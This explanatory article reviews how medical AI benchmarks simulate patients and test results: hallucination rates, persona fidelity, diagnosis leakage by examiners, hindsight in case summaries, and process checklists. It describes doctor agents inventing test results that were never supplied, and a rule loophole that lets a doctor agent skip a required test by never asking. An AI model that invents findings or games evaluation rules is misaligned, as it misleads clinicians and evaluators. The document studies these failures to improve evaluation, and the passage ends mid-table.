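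A false-premise probe is a question that assumes something the patient's record does not support. For the appendicitis patient, it could be "How long have you been taking tablets for your migraines?" She has no migraines on record, so she should reject the assumption. An agent that answers with a number of years has invented both an illness and a medicine.

A group of language models compares the replies with the record. It does so three times, and the researchers average the results into three measures:

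- **Coverage** is the share of the expected facts that the patient correctly discloses.
- **Precision** is the share of the clinical facts stated by the patient that the record supports.
- **Hallucination rate** measures how often the patient introduces symptoms, history, experiences or causal explanations without support in the record.

Suppose the three example probes are "Tell me about the pain", "Are you allergic to any medicines?" and the question about migraine tablets. The expected facts are that the patient's pain began yesterday, started around the navel and moved to the lower right, and that she is allergic to penicillin. She replies, in order, "It started yesterday round my navel, and I've been sick twice", "Penicillin" and "About two years."

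She has given three of the four expected facts, so coverage is 75%. The record supports three of her five clinical statements, so precision is 60%. MentalHospital defines the hallucination rate only in words. If it is the share of replies that contain an invention, the rate here is two out of three, or 67%.

A patient agent's hallucination rate can be lower than its share of unsupported facts. An agent with plain instructions and the whole record in its prompt had a precision of 86.10%, meaning 13.90% of the facts it stated were unsupported, but its hallucination rate was 7.80%. Its coverage was 72.40%. A second version kept the record as separate memories and retrieved only those relevant to the current topic, so it had less to read at once. This raised coverage to 84.83% and precision to 91.64%, and lowered the hallucination rate to 4.52%.

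The results combine all three types of probe, so they do not show whether the remaining inventions came mainly from false premises. False premises matter most when a doctor agent tends to ask leading questions.

### Thirty-seven kinds of patient

A persona can be checked only if someone has defined it. Kyung and colleagues use four axes:

- **Personality:** neutral, impatient, distrustful, overanxious, overly positive or verbose.
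- **Language proficiency:** basic, intermediate or advanced.
- **Recall of medical history:** high or low.
- **Cognitive confusion:** normal or highly confused.

Six personalities, three language levels and two recall levels give 36 combinations, and the highly confused patient is the 37th. This patient always has a neutral personality, intermediate language and high recall, because confusion combined with, say, poor recall would be hard to tell apart from either one alone.

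Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how well each of the eight models portrayed its personas, on a scale from 1 to 4, in conversations based on 108 profiles. The models' overall averages ranged only from 3.31 to 3.68. All eight scored 4.00 with the neutral personality and at least 3.94 with high recall, but their scores differed much more on the difficult patients.

| Model playing the patient | Distrustful | Impatient | Low recall | Highly confused |
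|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.00 | 3.76 | 3.31 | 3.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 4.00 | 3.41 | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.76 | 2.76 | 3.59 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.71 | 3.29 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24 | 3.18 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.67 | 3.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.71 | 2.18 | 3.25 | 3.50 |

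Qwen2.5 72B's overall personality score of 3.30 obscures its failure with one type of patient. It got perfect marks for neutral, overanxious, overly positive and verbose patients, but it could hardly play a distrustful one. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with distrustful patients. Kyung and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to avoid harmful output makes it hard for them to play hostile or unforthcoming characters. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

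Four general practitioners then each held 27 consultations with patients played by Llama 3.3 70B, and their ratings averaged 3.89 out of 4. Both they and the automatic judge had read a description of the persona before each rating, and distrust is easier to recognise in a reply when one expects it. Asking the raters to identify the persona from the conversation alone would be a harder test.

### Why cooperation can be a failure

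A patient agent's persona is part of its instructions, so an agent that passes every fact check may still break its role by being too helpful. If the appendicitis patient has low recall, she should answer the allergy question with "I think it was some antibiotic, I can't remember which" rather than "penicillin". If she is distrustful, she might first ask why the doctor needs to know. If she is confused, she might answer a different question.

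These obstacles test whether the doctor agent can find another way to identify the antibiotic, explain why it is asking, or repeat the question more simply. A patient agent that answers everything promptly and clearly removes this part of the test. The problem is similar to oversharing, except that here the doctor asked for the fact and got it too easily.

A patient's personality may greatly affect how hard the case is to diagnose. In Kyung and colleagues' simulated consultations, GPT-4o mini listed the correct diagnosis among its first five suggestions for 71% of the neutral patients, 94% of the overanxious ones and only 38% of the overly positive ones, who play down their symptoms. There were only 108 consultations across six personalities, and each consultation used a different case, so some of the gap may reflect easier or harder cases. Still, an overly positive patient that stopped playing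 down its symptoms would probably make the doctor agent look better than it is.

### Auditing the patients used in benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks report checks on the patient agents that they actually use.

Chen and colleagues had two physicians, with 35 and 41 years of experience, read 32 complete conversations from their general-practice benchmark. GPT-4o mini played the patient. Each of the 16 doctor models appeared in two of the conversations, one with a standard persona and one with a patient who had poor recall, was disoriented or both. The physicians judged 96.9% of the patient's replies consistent with the record and 93.8% realistic. They judged that the patient kept to its persona in 28 of the 32 conversations (87.5%).

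The percentages for facts and realism are shares of single replies, while the percentage for persona is a share of whole conversations. With an error rate of 3.1% per reply, about 15% of consultations with five patient replies would contain at least one error if the errors were spread evenly. The factual score also includes replies that give no medical information, such as greetings, and the physicians had instructions to pass these replies automatically.

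The persona result is less certain because, with 32 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 95%. The standard personas may also have been easy to play. If all four failures came from the 16 difficult patients, the agent kept to its role for only three quarters of them.

The choice of difficult patients also matters. Chen and colleagues selected them for poor recall and disorientation, traits that GPT-4o mini portrayed well in Kyung and colleagues' test. The model did much worse in that test with distrustful and impatient patients. The benchmark includes both personalities, but the audit gives a single figure for all personas, so it cannot show whether the weakness persists.

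*TeleMedBench* uses a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as its patient and has three language models judge the conversations. Factual accuracy is the share of replies that contradict nothing in the record, counting only replies that can be checked against it. The second measure, agenda completion, is based on a list of things each patient has to ask, disclose, correct, decide or share during the consultation. An item counts as complete only when the exchange has taken place, so a question needs a substantive answer from the doctor and a sign that the patient has understood or accepted it.

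| Measure | Judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | Judged by GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 99.54% | 98.93% | 97.89% |
| Agenda completion | 99.33% | 99.08% | 98.33% |

The patient clearly preserves most recorded facts, but the highest marks came from the model that had played the patient. The accuracy score it gave implies an error rate of 0.46%, while the score from GPT-6.1 Sol implies 2.11%, more than four times as high. The description of the check omits the number of conversations, so the precision of these rates is unclear.

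Agenda completion is a useful test of personality because it detects a passive patient, one that answers questions but might never mention its worry about radiation or correct a mistake in its history. However, the measure does not show whether the patient raised these matters as its persona would. It also partly depends on the doctor agent, since a patient cannot accept an answer that the doctor never gives.

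### Comparison with people playing patients

*Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with people playing the same patients, whereas the checks described so far compare it with its instructions. The system, AIPatient, runs on GPT-4 Turbo and looks up facts in a database built from hospital records. In a crossover design, 20 medical students worked through each of two cases twice, once with AIPatient and once with a person, which gave 40 conversations of each kind. Everyone typed through the same interface, which hid whether the patient was a person.

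The students rated AIPatient's emotions as more believable than those of the human players, at 4.37 against 3.74 on a five-point scale. They also rated it higher for following the case script, at 4.32 against 4.08, but that difference was not statistically significant. In interviews, some students said AIPatient was too wordy and not very responsive to unusual questions.

The result is encouraging, but the human players were trained volunteers without a medical background, and the paper gives their number as eight in one place and ten in another. Because they typed their answers, they also couldn't use tone, expression and posture, which actors use to convey pain or fear. Students may have recognised AIPatient by its speed, since they reported fewer technical difficulties, such as delays, with it. A student taking a history can also notice when a patient contradicts herself, but would normally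 not know whether her answers match the script.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* takes 21 transcripts of people playing patients with respiratory complaints and replaces the patient's lines with replies from ten language models, keeping the doctor's lines unchanged. For each model and setting, this produces 1,095 pairs of human and generated answers to the same questions. The paper uses no raters to assess them.

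The generated answers often meant much the same as the human ones but differed in style. People averaged 12.9 words per reply, close to GPT-4o (11.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2). Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 words, Llama 3.3 70B 38.9 and Mixtral 8x7B 89.7. Every model used fewer fillers and other interjections than people did, and a more varied vocabulary. People also repeated themselves more.

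The models' answers also stayed closer to the questions, scoring 0.665 to 0.730 on one measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.597 for people's answers. A person may pause, wander or answer only part of a question, while a model tends to respond to exactly what the doctor has just said. This makes the conversation unnaturally neat, though it is a milder problem than echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role.

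An automatic classifier also found less emotion in the human replies, labelling 69.3% of them neutral. The models' share of neutral replies was 18.3 percentage points lower on average, with more fear, disgust and sadness. The labels are crude, and some of the "disgust" probably reflects talk about phlegm. Yu and colleagues' students preferred the more expressive patient, so readers may see explicit statements of fear as realistic, even though people playing patients make fewer of them.

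Fluency is therefore poor evidence of human likeness, and no model came closest to people on every measure. The comparison is limited because it used people acting as patients as its reference and did not test whether clinicians would notice the same differences. The doctor's questions were also fixed, so a long reply could not change what the doctor asked next. In a live consultation, a 90-word answer might cover the next three questions before the doctor could ask them.

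### When accuracy and lifelike behaviour conflict

Some realistic answers count as errors in a fact check. A patient with poor recall should leave out facts that are in the record, which lowers coverage. A confused patient might say the pain started this morning and then say it started yesterday, which adds a contradiction.

Human raters can also mistake traits that the persona requires for faults in the simulator. In Kyung and colleagues' 108 clinician consultations, only five patients received a low rating for realism. Four of the five had low language proficiency, and three of those four also had poor recall. The clinicians most often chose "unnatural tone" and "inconsistent behavior" as their reasons, apparently in response to the limited vocabulary and memory lapses that the personas required.

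Lifelike behaviour can also cause errors. When *MentalHospital* added instructions about how each patient presents symptoms to its plain agent, clinicians' ratings of realism rose from 2.12 to 4.12 out of 5, and the hallucination rate rose from 7.80% to 9.04%. If the rate counts replies, the increase is about three replies out of 240 and may be due to chance. With topic-by-topic memory added, the hallucination rate fell to 3.08% and realism stayed high, at 4.17.

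This suggests that designers can avoid much of the conflict by having the agent settle the facts before deciding how to express them. MentalHospital's full patient first works out the content of its answer and then expresses it in character. AIPatient also retrieves the facts first, then rewrites the answer to fit the personality. Yu and colleagues tested 32 personality types and found that rewriting lost a median of 2% of the information, and at most 5.88%.

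Separating the two steps works less well for confusion, which changes what the patient says as well as how they say it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, argue that written instructions are too coarse to distinguish a mild problem with attention from a severe problem with memory. They collect paired examples of impaired and healthy speech and calculate the average difference between the model's internal states for each. They then add this difference to the model's internal state at randomly chosen words as it writes, and adding it more often makes the impairment more severe. In their tests, this method controlled severity 18.54% better than the best alternative.

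The method suits training, where a student needs to practise with many degrees of impairment. Its randomness is a drawback when comparing doctor agents, because the patient's memory may fail on the allergy with one doctor and on last week's shopping with another. As with talkative patients, a case writer can avoid this by deciding beforehand which facts the patient has forgotten or muddled. A scorer could then accept "I can't remember" only for those facts.

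The purpose of the simulation also limits how extreme a persona should be. One clinician in Kyung and colleagues' study found an impatient patient so realistic that it was upsetting. Another complained that some patients were irritable enough to disrupt the interview, and that in practice they "would likely leave rather than continue the conversation." A benchmark patient that left after two questions might be realistic, but researchers would learn little about how well the doctor agent takes a history.

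## Examiners that supply test results

An examiner that supplies test results must respond to every request, even for tests the real patient never had. Its mistakes can matter more than those of a talkative simulated patient, because a single scan report may be enough to determine the diagnosis.

### From request to result

The examiner returns the recorded result when a request is specific, and normally refuses a vague one such as "some blood tests".

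Supplying a test result is difficult when the record doesn't contain one. For example, the doctor agent might order a C-reactive protein test, which measures inflammation, for the appendicitis patient, even though the patient's real doctors never ordered one.

When the record lacks a requested test, the examiner could report no abnormality, as the one in AI Hospital does, but this may be false. If the record contains an ultrasound scan showing a swollen appendix and the doctor agent orders a CT scan instead, a normal CT report contradicts the ultrasound. Fan and colleagues found errors in only about 3 of the 242 requests they checked, but they checked whether the examiner understood the request and returned the matching result, so a false "no abnormality" could pass.

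The examiner could also reply truthfully that nobody did the test, but this gives the doctor agent a clue about which tests the real doctors considered worth ordering. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in their pilot studies for *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The reply "Not Available" signalled that a request departed from the published case, and it discouraged other reasonable approaches.

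Nori and colleagues therefore had their examiner generate realistic results for tests missing from the record, consistent with the rest of the case and not marked as invented. This keeps the examiner's replies from revealing which tests are in the record, but it means that some of the doctor agent's evidence is generated by a language model rather than taken from the case.

### How an examiner gives too much away

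An examiner can interpret a result as well as volunteer results that nobody requested. "White cells raised, consistent with appendicitis" gives the doctor agent a conclusion that it should have to reach itself. Even a refusal can contain a hint, as in "Please name a specific test, such as an ultrasound of the appendix."

A reader of the transcript can spot all of these, but results that always match the textbook are harder to notice. Some people with appendicitis have a normal C-reactive protein, especially early on. An examiner given the diagnosis may still generate a high value every time, because appendicitis usually raises it. Each result looks believable, but the simulated patients as a group become easier to diagnose than real ones. Researchers can detect this only by comparing many generated results with real ones.

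### Replay, gatekeepers and trained simulators

The simplest examiner returns only test results that are already in the record. The benchmark MIMIC-CDM works this way and also masks the names of diagnoses in the results, according to *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026). Nori and colleagues instead use a "gatekeeper", a general-purpose language model given the case file and prompted with rules for what it may disclose. DiagGym (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller model trained on hospital records to predict test results from a patient's profile.

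| | Replay | Prompted gatekeeper | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | MIMIC-CDM | Nori and colleagues' Gatekeeper | DiagGym |
| Where results come from | The patient's record | The case file, or the model if the file has no result | A model trained on many patients' results |
| If nobody did the test | No result | A generated result | A generated result |
| Main weakness | Gaps show which tests the real doctors ordered | Generated values may be uninformative or too typical | The model may have memorised cases from its training |

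Both the gatekeeper and DiagGym receive the patient's final diagnosis. This helps them keep generated results consistent with the disease, but it also means they could leak the diagnosis.

### The gatekeeper behind Microsoft's results

The best-known results with a gatekeeper come from MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth controls costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

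EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The journal *Science* published the study in October 2026.

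Both sets of cases belong to SDBench, the benchmark that Nori and colleagues introduced in the study's 2025 preprint. Yildirim (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*, confirms that the *Science* paper is the published version of that preprint. The following details come from the preprint and may have changed before publication. The gatekeeper was OpenAI's o4-mini, with access to the full case file and the final diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules, which forbid it to interpret results, give hints or offer diagnostic impressions. It may disclose a finding that identifies one particular disease only when the doctor orders the exact test that would confirm that disease.

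The gatekeeper also answers questions about the patient's history, in clinical language, so SDBench has no separate patient agent. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about this directly and the gatekeeper confirmed it, though a real patient might have denied it. MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis after $795 of care, while the model o3, working alone, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

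Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for clues to the diagnosis, unrequested findings, interpretations and decisive results given too early. The reviewers flagged eight but, after discussion, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis. With this sample, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.7% per reply. Physicians in the study made about 14 requests per case, so if each request got its own reply, up to a tenth of cases could contain a leak.

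That is a good result for open leaks, but reviewing replies one at a time cannot detect values that are too typical. The risk also grows with the number of tests ordered, because the examiner has to generate a result for each test missing from the case file. SDBench discourages indiscriminate ordering by estimating what each test would cost. In the preprint, o3 working alone averaged $7,850 per case, while one version of MAI-DxO was slightly more accurate at about $2,400.

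The physicians in the preprint typed their requests to the same gatekeeper as the AI systems, so both had access to any leaks. MAI-DxO could still have benefited more, for example if language models are better than physicians at recognising textbook patterns generated by another language model. A planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston would avoid this problem, because MAI-DxO would question real patients and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians. EconoTimes points out that the current scores come from simulated cases and do not show whether the system would improve patients' health.

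### Does it matter if the examiner knows the diagnosis?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an examiner that knows the diagnosis produces results that point to it too strongly. Their audit, HINDAUDIT, looks for hindsight, meaning information that reaches the doctor agent only because someone already knew the answer. It examines three channels: the diagnosis given to the examiner, the rest of the record given to the examiner, and the case text the doctor agent reads at the start.

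The data are 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one US medical centre. Each admission falls into one of 50 common diagnostic categories. Most served as training data, and 460 others were used to test the results examiners.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same examiners with different amounts of information:

- **Full profile:** the patient's history from the discharge summary, plus the final diagnosis.
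- **History only:** the same history without the diagnosis.
- **Complaint only:** the patient's sex and main complaint on arrival.

Comparing the full profile with the history alone shows the effect of stating the diagnosis, and comparing it with the complaint alone shows the effect of everything the hospital recorded after the complaint.

The examiners then generated results only for laboratory tests that the patients had really had, so that the simulated results could be compared with real ones. Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly the results pointed to the diagnosis by using judges, which are statistical classifiers trained on real patients' results to predict the category of diagnosis. The training data included no simulated results, so the judges could not learn patterns specific to an examiner. If an examiner leaked the diagnosis into its numbers, the judges should predict the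 category better from simulated results than from real ones.

Stating the diagnosis raised the judges' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points across five examiners and made no measurable difference for the gatekeepers.

The examiners may still have been influenced by hindsight. A text classifier identified the correct category in 55.9% of cases from the discharge history alone, but in only 40.0% from all the real examination results together. An examiner that has read the history can therefore often guess the diagnosis, so telling it the diagnosis adds little. Every examiner tested gave slightly more diagnostic results with the full profile than with the complaint alone.

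### The registered tests

Zhu and colleagues wrote down the hypothesis, measure and criterion for success before each main test, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards. However, they designed each new round of tests after seeing the results of the previous one, and they kept the plans in an internal record.

| Comparison, in the order of the tests | Difference found | Criterion met? |
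|---|---|---|
| Small trained simulator with the diagnosis, against real results | Judge's accuracy 8.0 points lower | No |
| 14B gatekeeper with the diagnosis, against the same gatekeeper without it | Judge's accuracy 0.7 points higher | No |
| 14B gatekeeper with the full profile, against real results and against complaint only | Probability of the correct category 0.143 lower and 0.017 higher | No |
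| Benchmark summary against main complaint, both read by text classifiers | Probability of the correct category 0.002 higher | No |
| Doctor agent's score with a full-profile gatekeeper, against a complaint-only gatekeeper | No difference | No |
| 32B gatekeeper with the full profile, against real results | Probability of the correct category 0.117 lower | No |
| Benchmark summaries and discharge histories against information from arrival, all read by language models | Models' accuracy 11.1 and 18.1 points higher | Yes |

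The "B" figures give model size in billions of parameters, the numbers set during training. The third test required the gatekeeper's results to be more diagnostic than both alternatives. It failed because they were slightly more diagnostic than results generated from the complaint alone, but not more diagnostic than the other alternative.

The test of benchmark summaries failed because of a poorly chosen measure, which compared the probabilities that two classifiers gave to the correct category. The classifier for summaries was less confident in general, but it chose the correct category 13.4 percentage points more often than the other classifier. Zhu and colleagues still count the test as failed, as their rules required.

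### How much of the signal survives

Real results turned out to be more diagnostic than simulated ones. Zhu and colleagues express the difference as signal retention, the share of the real results' diagnostic information that the simulated results preserve:

**Signal retention = (p_sim − c) / (p_real − c)**

Here p_sim is the average probability that a judge gives to the correct category after reading simulated results, and p_real is the same average for real results. The chance level, c, is 1/50 (0.02) because there are 50 categories. A retention of 1 means the simulated results are as informative as the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than chance.

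For a group of diagnoses that doctors usually make from laboratory tests, the average probability was 0.264 with real results and 0.110 with results from a 32B gatekeeper. Subtracting the chance level of 0.02 from both gives a retention of 0.090 / 0.244, or 37%. Without the subtraction, the figure would be 42%, because it would include what a blind guess also achieves.

The table gives the retention across all 460 cases, with each examiner using the full profile and generating each result separately.

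| Results examiner | Linear judge | Boosted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 43% |
| Gatekeeper, Phi-4 14B | 20% | 49% |
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 62% |
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5 32B | 32% | 58% |
| DiagGym, 7B | 72% | 76% |

The linear judge adds up the evidence from each value, while the boosted judge can also use combinations of values. The boosted judge finds much more signal in the gatekeepers' results, so the exact percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced them. DiagGym does better with both judges, even though the boosted judge also uses "abnormal" labels, which DiagGym never writes.

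A doctor agent that orders the right test from one of these gatekeepers may therefore get a less useful answer than a real doctor would. A larger gatekeeper did not reliably fix this, since with the linear judge the 72B model did no better than the 32B one.

DiagGym was trained on the same hospital database, so it might have memorized some of the patients' data. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 225 cases that its developers had excluded from training, and retention was almost the same, at 70%.

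These figures do not transfer directly to SDBench. The gatekeepers in HINDAUDIT had to generate every laboratory result, while SDBench's gatekeeper can look up results in the case file and generates only the missing ones. Zhu and colleagues also used only open models on their own server, to avoid sending patient records to outside companies. A stronger model such as o4-mini might preserve more of the signal. The audit also covers only laboratory results. Reports on scans and tissue samples are free text, which gives an examiner with access to the diagnosis more ways to hint at it.

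### When generated results help the doctor agent

Test results that give a statistical judge less signal do not necessarily lower the doctor agent's score. In the registered agent test, a doctor agent running on Qwen2.5 14B could order up to five groups of laboratory tests in each of 721 cases. It identified the correct category in 20.7% of cases with real results, 19.3% with a gatekeeper's results and 19.6% with no results. Because the agent barely used the results, the test cannot show whether their source matters.

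Zhu and colleagues then looked at the 175 cases in eight categories that these laboratory tests usually establish, such as kidney failure and urinary tract infection. Here a stronger 32B agent did use the results. Its accuracy was 4.0 percentage points (seven cases) higher when the gatekeeper had the full profile than when it had only the complaint. When a case counted as correct if the right category was among the agent's top five, the agent scored 9.1 points higher with the full-profile gatekeeper's results than with the complaint-only gatekeeper's, and 8.0 points higher than with real results.

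The agent therefore benefited from results that were less informative to the judge. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the values were typical of textbook cases. They looked at real results that were normal even though the patient's diagnosis usually comes with abnormal ones. The 32B gatekeeper changed 61% of these to the typical abnormal result when it had the full profile, and 39% when it had only the complaint. A doctor agent that looks for a few decisive values would benefit from this, even if the other values were less informative than real ones.

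This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Zhu and colleagues chose the eight categories after the main test, made several comparisons without correcting for their number, and did not test the agent with a gatekeeper that had the history but not the diagnosis. The finding justifies a larger test of agents that depend on test results.

These results give little reason to dismiss MAI-DxO's lead, since the largest effect is 9.1 points and MAI-DxO was 47 points ahead of physicians who could use references. But the models and cases are very different, so the effect of SDBench's gatekeeper could be larger or smaller.

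### What the opening text gives away

The largest effect in HINDAUDIT came from the text that the doctor agent reads before it orders any tests. If that text already points to the answer, a results examiner may be unable to keep the evaluation valid even if it follows every rule.

Benchmark builders often have a language model write this text from the patient's record. Following DiagGym's method, Zhu and colleagues told the model to include only what was known before the patient reached hospital, then filtered out summaries that stated the diagnosis. The filter removed 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of the rest still contained a word from the diagnosis.

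They compared these summaries with the history in the discharge summary and with a reconstruction of what hospital staff knew when the patient arrived. The reconstruction contained the patient's sex, main complaint, vital signs, pain score, urgency rating, allergies, and past and family illnesses. Four language models read each version and chose among the 50 categories without ordering any tests. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the four models.

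| Text the models read | Original 1,053 cases | Same cases, diagnosis words deleted | Replication in 1,091 other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Reconstruction of arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

The original comparison was exploratory, but the replication was the only registered test to meet its criterion. Deleting the diagnosis words lowered every score but did not narrow the gap. Style also explains little of the gap, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points when a language model rewrote the reconstruction as a narrative like the benchmark summary. The wording of the prompt mattered more. One model gained 20.7 points from the discharge history with one prompt and 7.1 points with another.

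The appendicitis patient shows why deleting the name of a diagnosis is not enough to hide it. On arrival, a nurse might record "19-year-old woman, abdominal pain." A summary written after the operation might add that the pain began around the navel and moved to the lower right. This summary never mentions appendicitis, but most doctors would think of it at once. In the real data, the most helpful words for a text classifier included "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" for a blocked bowel.

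Replacing diagnosis words with a placeholder can add a clue. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the placeholders showed where and how often the diagnosis had appeared in the summary.

The gaps of 14.2 and 19.8 points are an upper bound on the effect of hindsight because some of the extra detail may be legitimate. The patient might have told the first doctor she saw that the pain had moved, or the writer of the summary might have picked out that detail because it fits appendicitis. MIMIC-IV doesn't contain emergency doctors' notes from the time, so nobody can separate the two explanations with these data.

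The bound is not completely strict, because the past and family illnesses in the reconstruction also come from the discharge summary and could contain some hindsight. This probably matters little, since the models did almost no better with the reconstruction than with sex and main complaint alone.

SDBench also begins with a text written after the event. One opening mentions that the patient was in a hospital in Argentina and gives one exact blood value. These openings are only two or three sentences long, and Zhu and colleagues did not test them, but the choice of details could guide a doctor agent in the same way.

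Ordering tests reduced the advantage of the benchmark summary and discharge history over the reconstruction but did not remove it. Zhu and colleagues had six doctor agents read the different texts and then submit up to eight requests, which a program answered from the real record. Average accuracy was 30.7% with the reconstruction, 37.9% with the benchmark summary and 43.2% with the discharge history. These scores should therefore not be read as accuracy at the bedside, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks also report a score based on information available at arrival.

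The six agents ranked almost the same with the summary as with the reconstruction. Of the 15 pairs, only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 32B changed order. They were 0.7 points apart with the summary and 2.6 points apart with the reconstruction. The usual case text may therefore be enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to separate two agents with similar scores.

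## Detecting steps the doctor skips

A doctor agent can diagnose appendicitis correctly and still prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A score for the final diagnosis doesn't reflect that error, even if the patient agent and the results examiner made no mistakes. To detect it, researchers have to list what the doctor should do in each case and check the transcript against that list.

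### Turning the role into a checklist

Four kinds of rule cover most of a doctor agent's role.

| Kind of rule | Example for the appendicitis patient | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Required step | Examine the abdomen | The doctor agent never examines it |
| Conditional step | If prescribing an antibiotic, ask about allergies | The doctor agent prescribes one and never asks |
| Order constraint | Ask about allergies before prescribing | The doctor agent asks only afterwards |
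| Forbidden act | Do not invent a test result | The doctor agent reports a result that nobody supplied |

A program can check the simplest rules. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), which simulates outpatient visits, the doctor agent may only ask questions, request a test, call in other specialists or finish. It may ask at most two questions per message, may not repeat a question, and must finish with exactly one diagnosis.

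Clinical steps need more careful wording. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) sorts mistakes into omissions, wrong actions and delays, and its instructions replace words such as "adequate" with specific criteria. For example, "took an adequate history" might become "asked when the pain began and whether it had moved", which two graders are more likely to agree on.

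Steps that are required only under certain conditions are also hard to check. Suppose the doctor agent must order a pregnancy test if the patient's period is late. If the rule applies only when the doctor agent knows the period is late, the doctor agent can avoid the test by never asking. Applying the rule whenever the case record lists a late period closes this gap, but the doctor agent may then be marked down for missing a fact that the patient agent withheld.

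*MedConsultBench* (2026) scores whether the doctor agent obtained the minimum necessary information before diagnosing. A separate score covers the order of the agent's questions, such as whether it asked about the warning signs of the main diagnoses before minor details.

Invented results are easiest to detect when the simulation keeps a complete log. *MedEvoEval* uses a fixed lookup instead of a language model to supply test results, so researchers can compare every result the doctor agent mentions with what the lookup returned. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) has a rating question for invention, separate from those about missing and inappropriate investigations.

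### Three measures and a worked example

Three numbers summarize how well a doctor agent followed its checklist:

- **Required-step recall** = required steps completed / required steps that apply to the case. Conditional steps count when their condition holds.
- **Order violations** = number of order constraints broken by steps that the doctor agent did carry out.
- **Critical omissions** = number of missed steps whose absence could seriously harm the patient. Clinicians should choose these steps before the test, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

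Suppose two doctor agents see the appendicitis patient. Both diagnose appendicitis and prescribe an antibiotic.

| Required step | First doctor agent | Second doctor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when the pain began | Yes | Yes |
| Ask whether the pain has moved | Yes | Yes |
| Ask about vomiting and appetite | Yes | No |
| Ask about past operations | No | No |
| Ask about allergies (critical) | **No** | Yes |
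| Examine the abdomen | Yes | Yes |
| Order a blood count | Yes | Yes |
| Order an ultrasound scan | Yes | Yes |
| Refer to a surgeon (critical) | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the plan to the patient | No | No |

Both doctor agents complete 7 of the 10 required steps, so each has a required-step recall of 70%. But the first makes a critical omission: it never asks about allergies, so it may prescribe a penicillin without knowing whether the patient is allergic. If it asked only after prescribing, its recall would rise to 80%, with one order violation, but the question could come too late to protect the patient. Recall should therefore be reported together with critical omissions and order violations.

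Weights help only a little. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, have clinicians give each required step and each forbidden act a weight of 1 or 2. Their score, which cannot fall below zero, is:

**Process score = (weights of required steps completed − weights of forbidden acts committed) / weights of all required steps**

If the two critical steps in the example have a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, the total is 12. The first doctor agent scores 8/12, or 67%, and the second 9/12, or 75%. The gap of eight percentage points does not show that only one of them endangered the patient. If the first agent also invented a test result, an error with a weight of 2, its score would fall to 6/12, or 50%.

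### Checklists from medical teaching

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedSP1000, a large benchmark of this kind with 1,638 cases and 24,602 checklist items, about 15 per case. Both come from peer-reviewed materials that medical schools use to teach with standardized patients.

A software agent divided each case into four sets of files: the opening information for the doctor agent, the patient agent's script, the test results and events for an "environment controller", and the marker's checklist. It copied the original documents into each set and deleted what that role should not see, so it did not have to rewrite any medical facts.

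Each case is a fixed sequence of stages, such as the patient's arrival and a later deterioration. The doctor agent can speak to the patient, take actions and signal that it has finished the current stage. After that signal, the controller starts the next stage or ends the case. Turns are unlimited, so a doctor agent cannot miss a step by running out of them.

The table gives the percentage of checklist items that each model completed. These figures pool the items from all cases, so cases with longer checklists count for more.

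| Model playing the doctor | All items | Patient care | Communication | Learning from errors and recognising limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4 | 67.7 | 56.2 | 25.8 |
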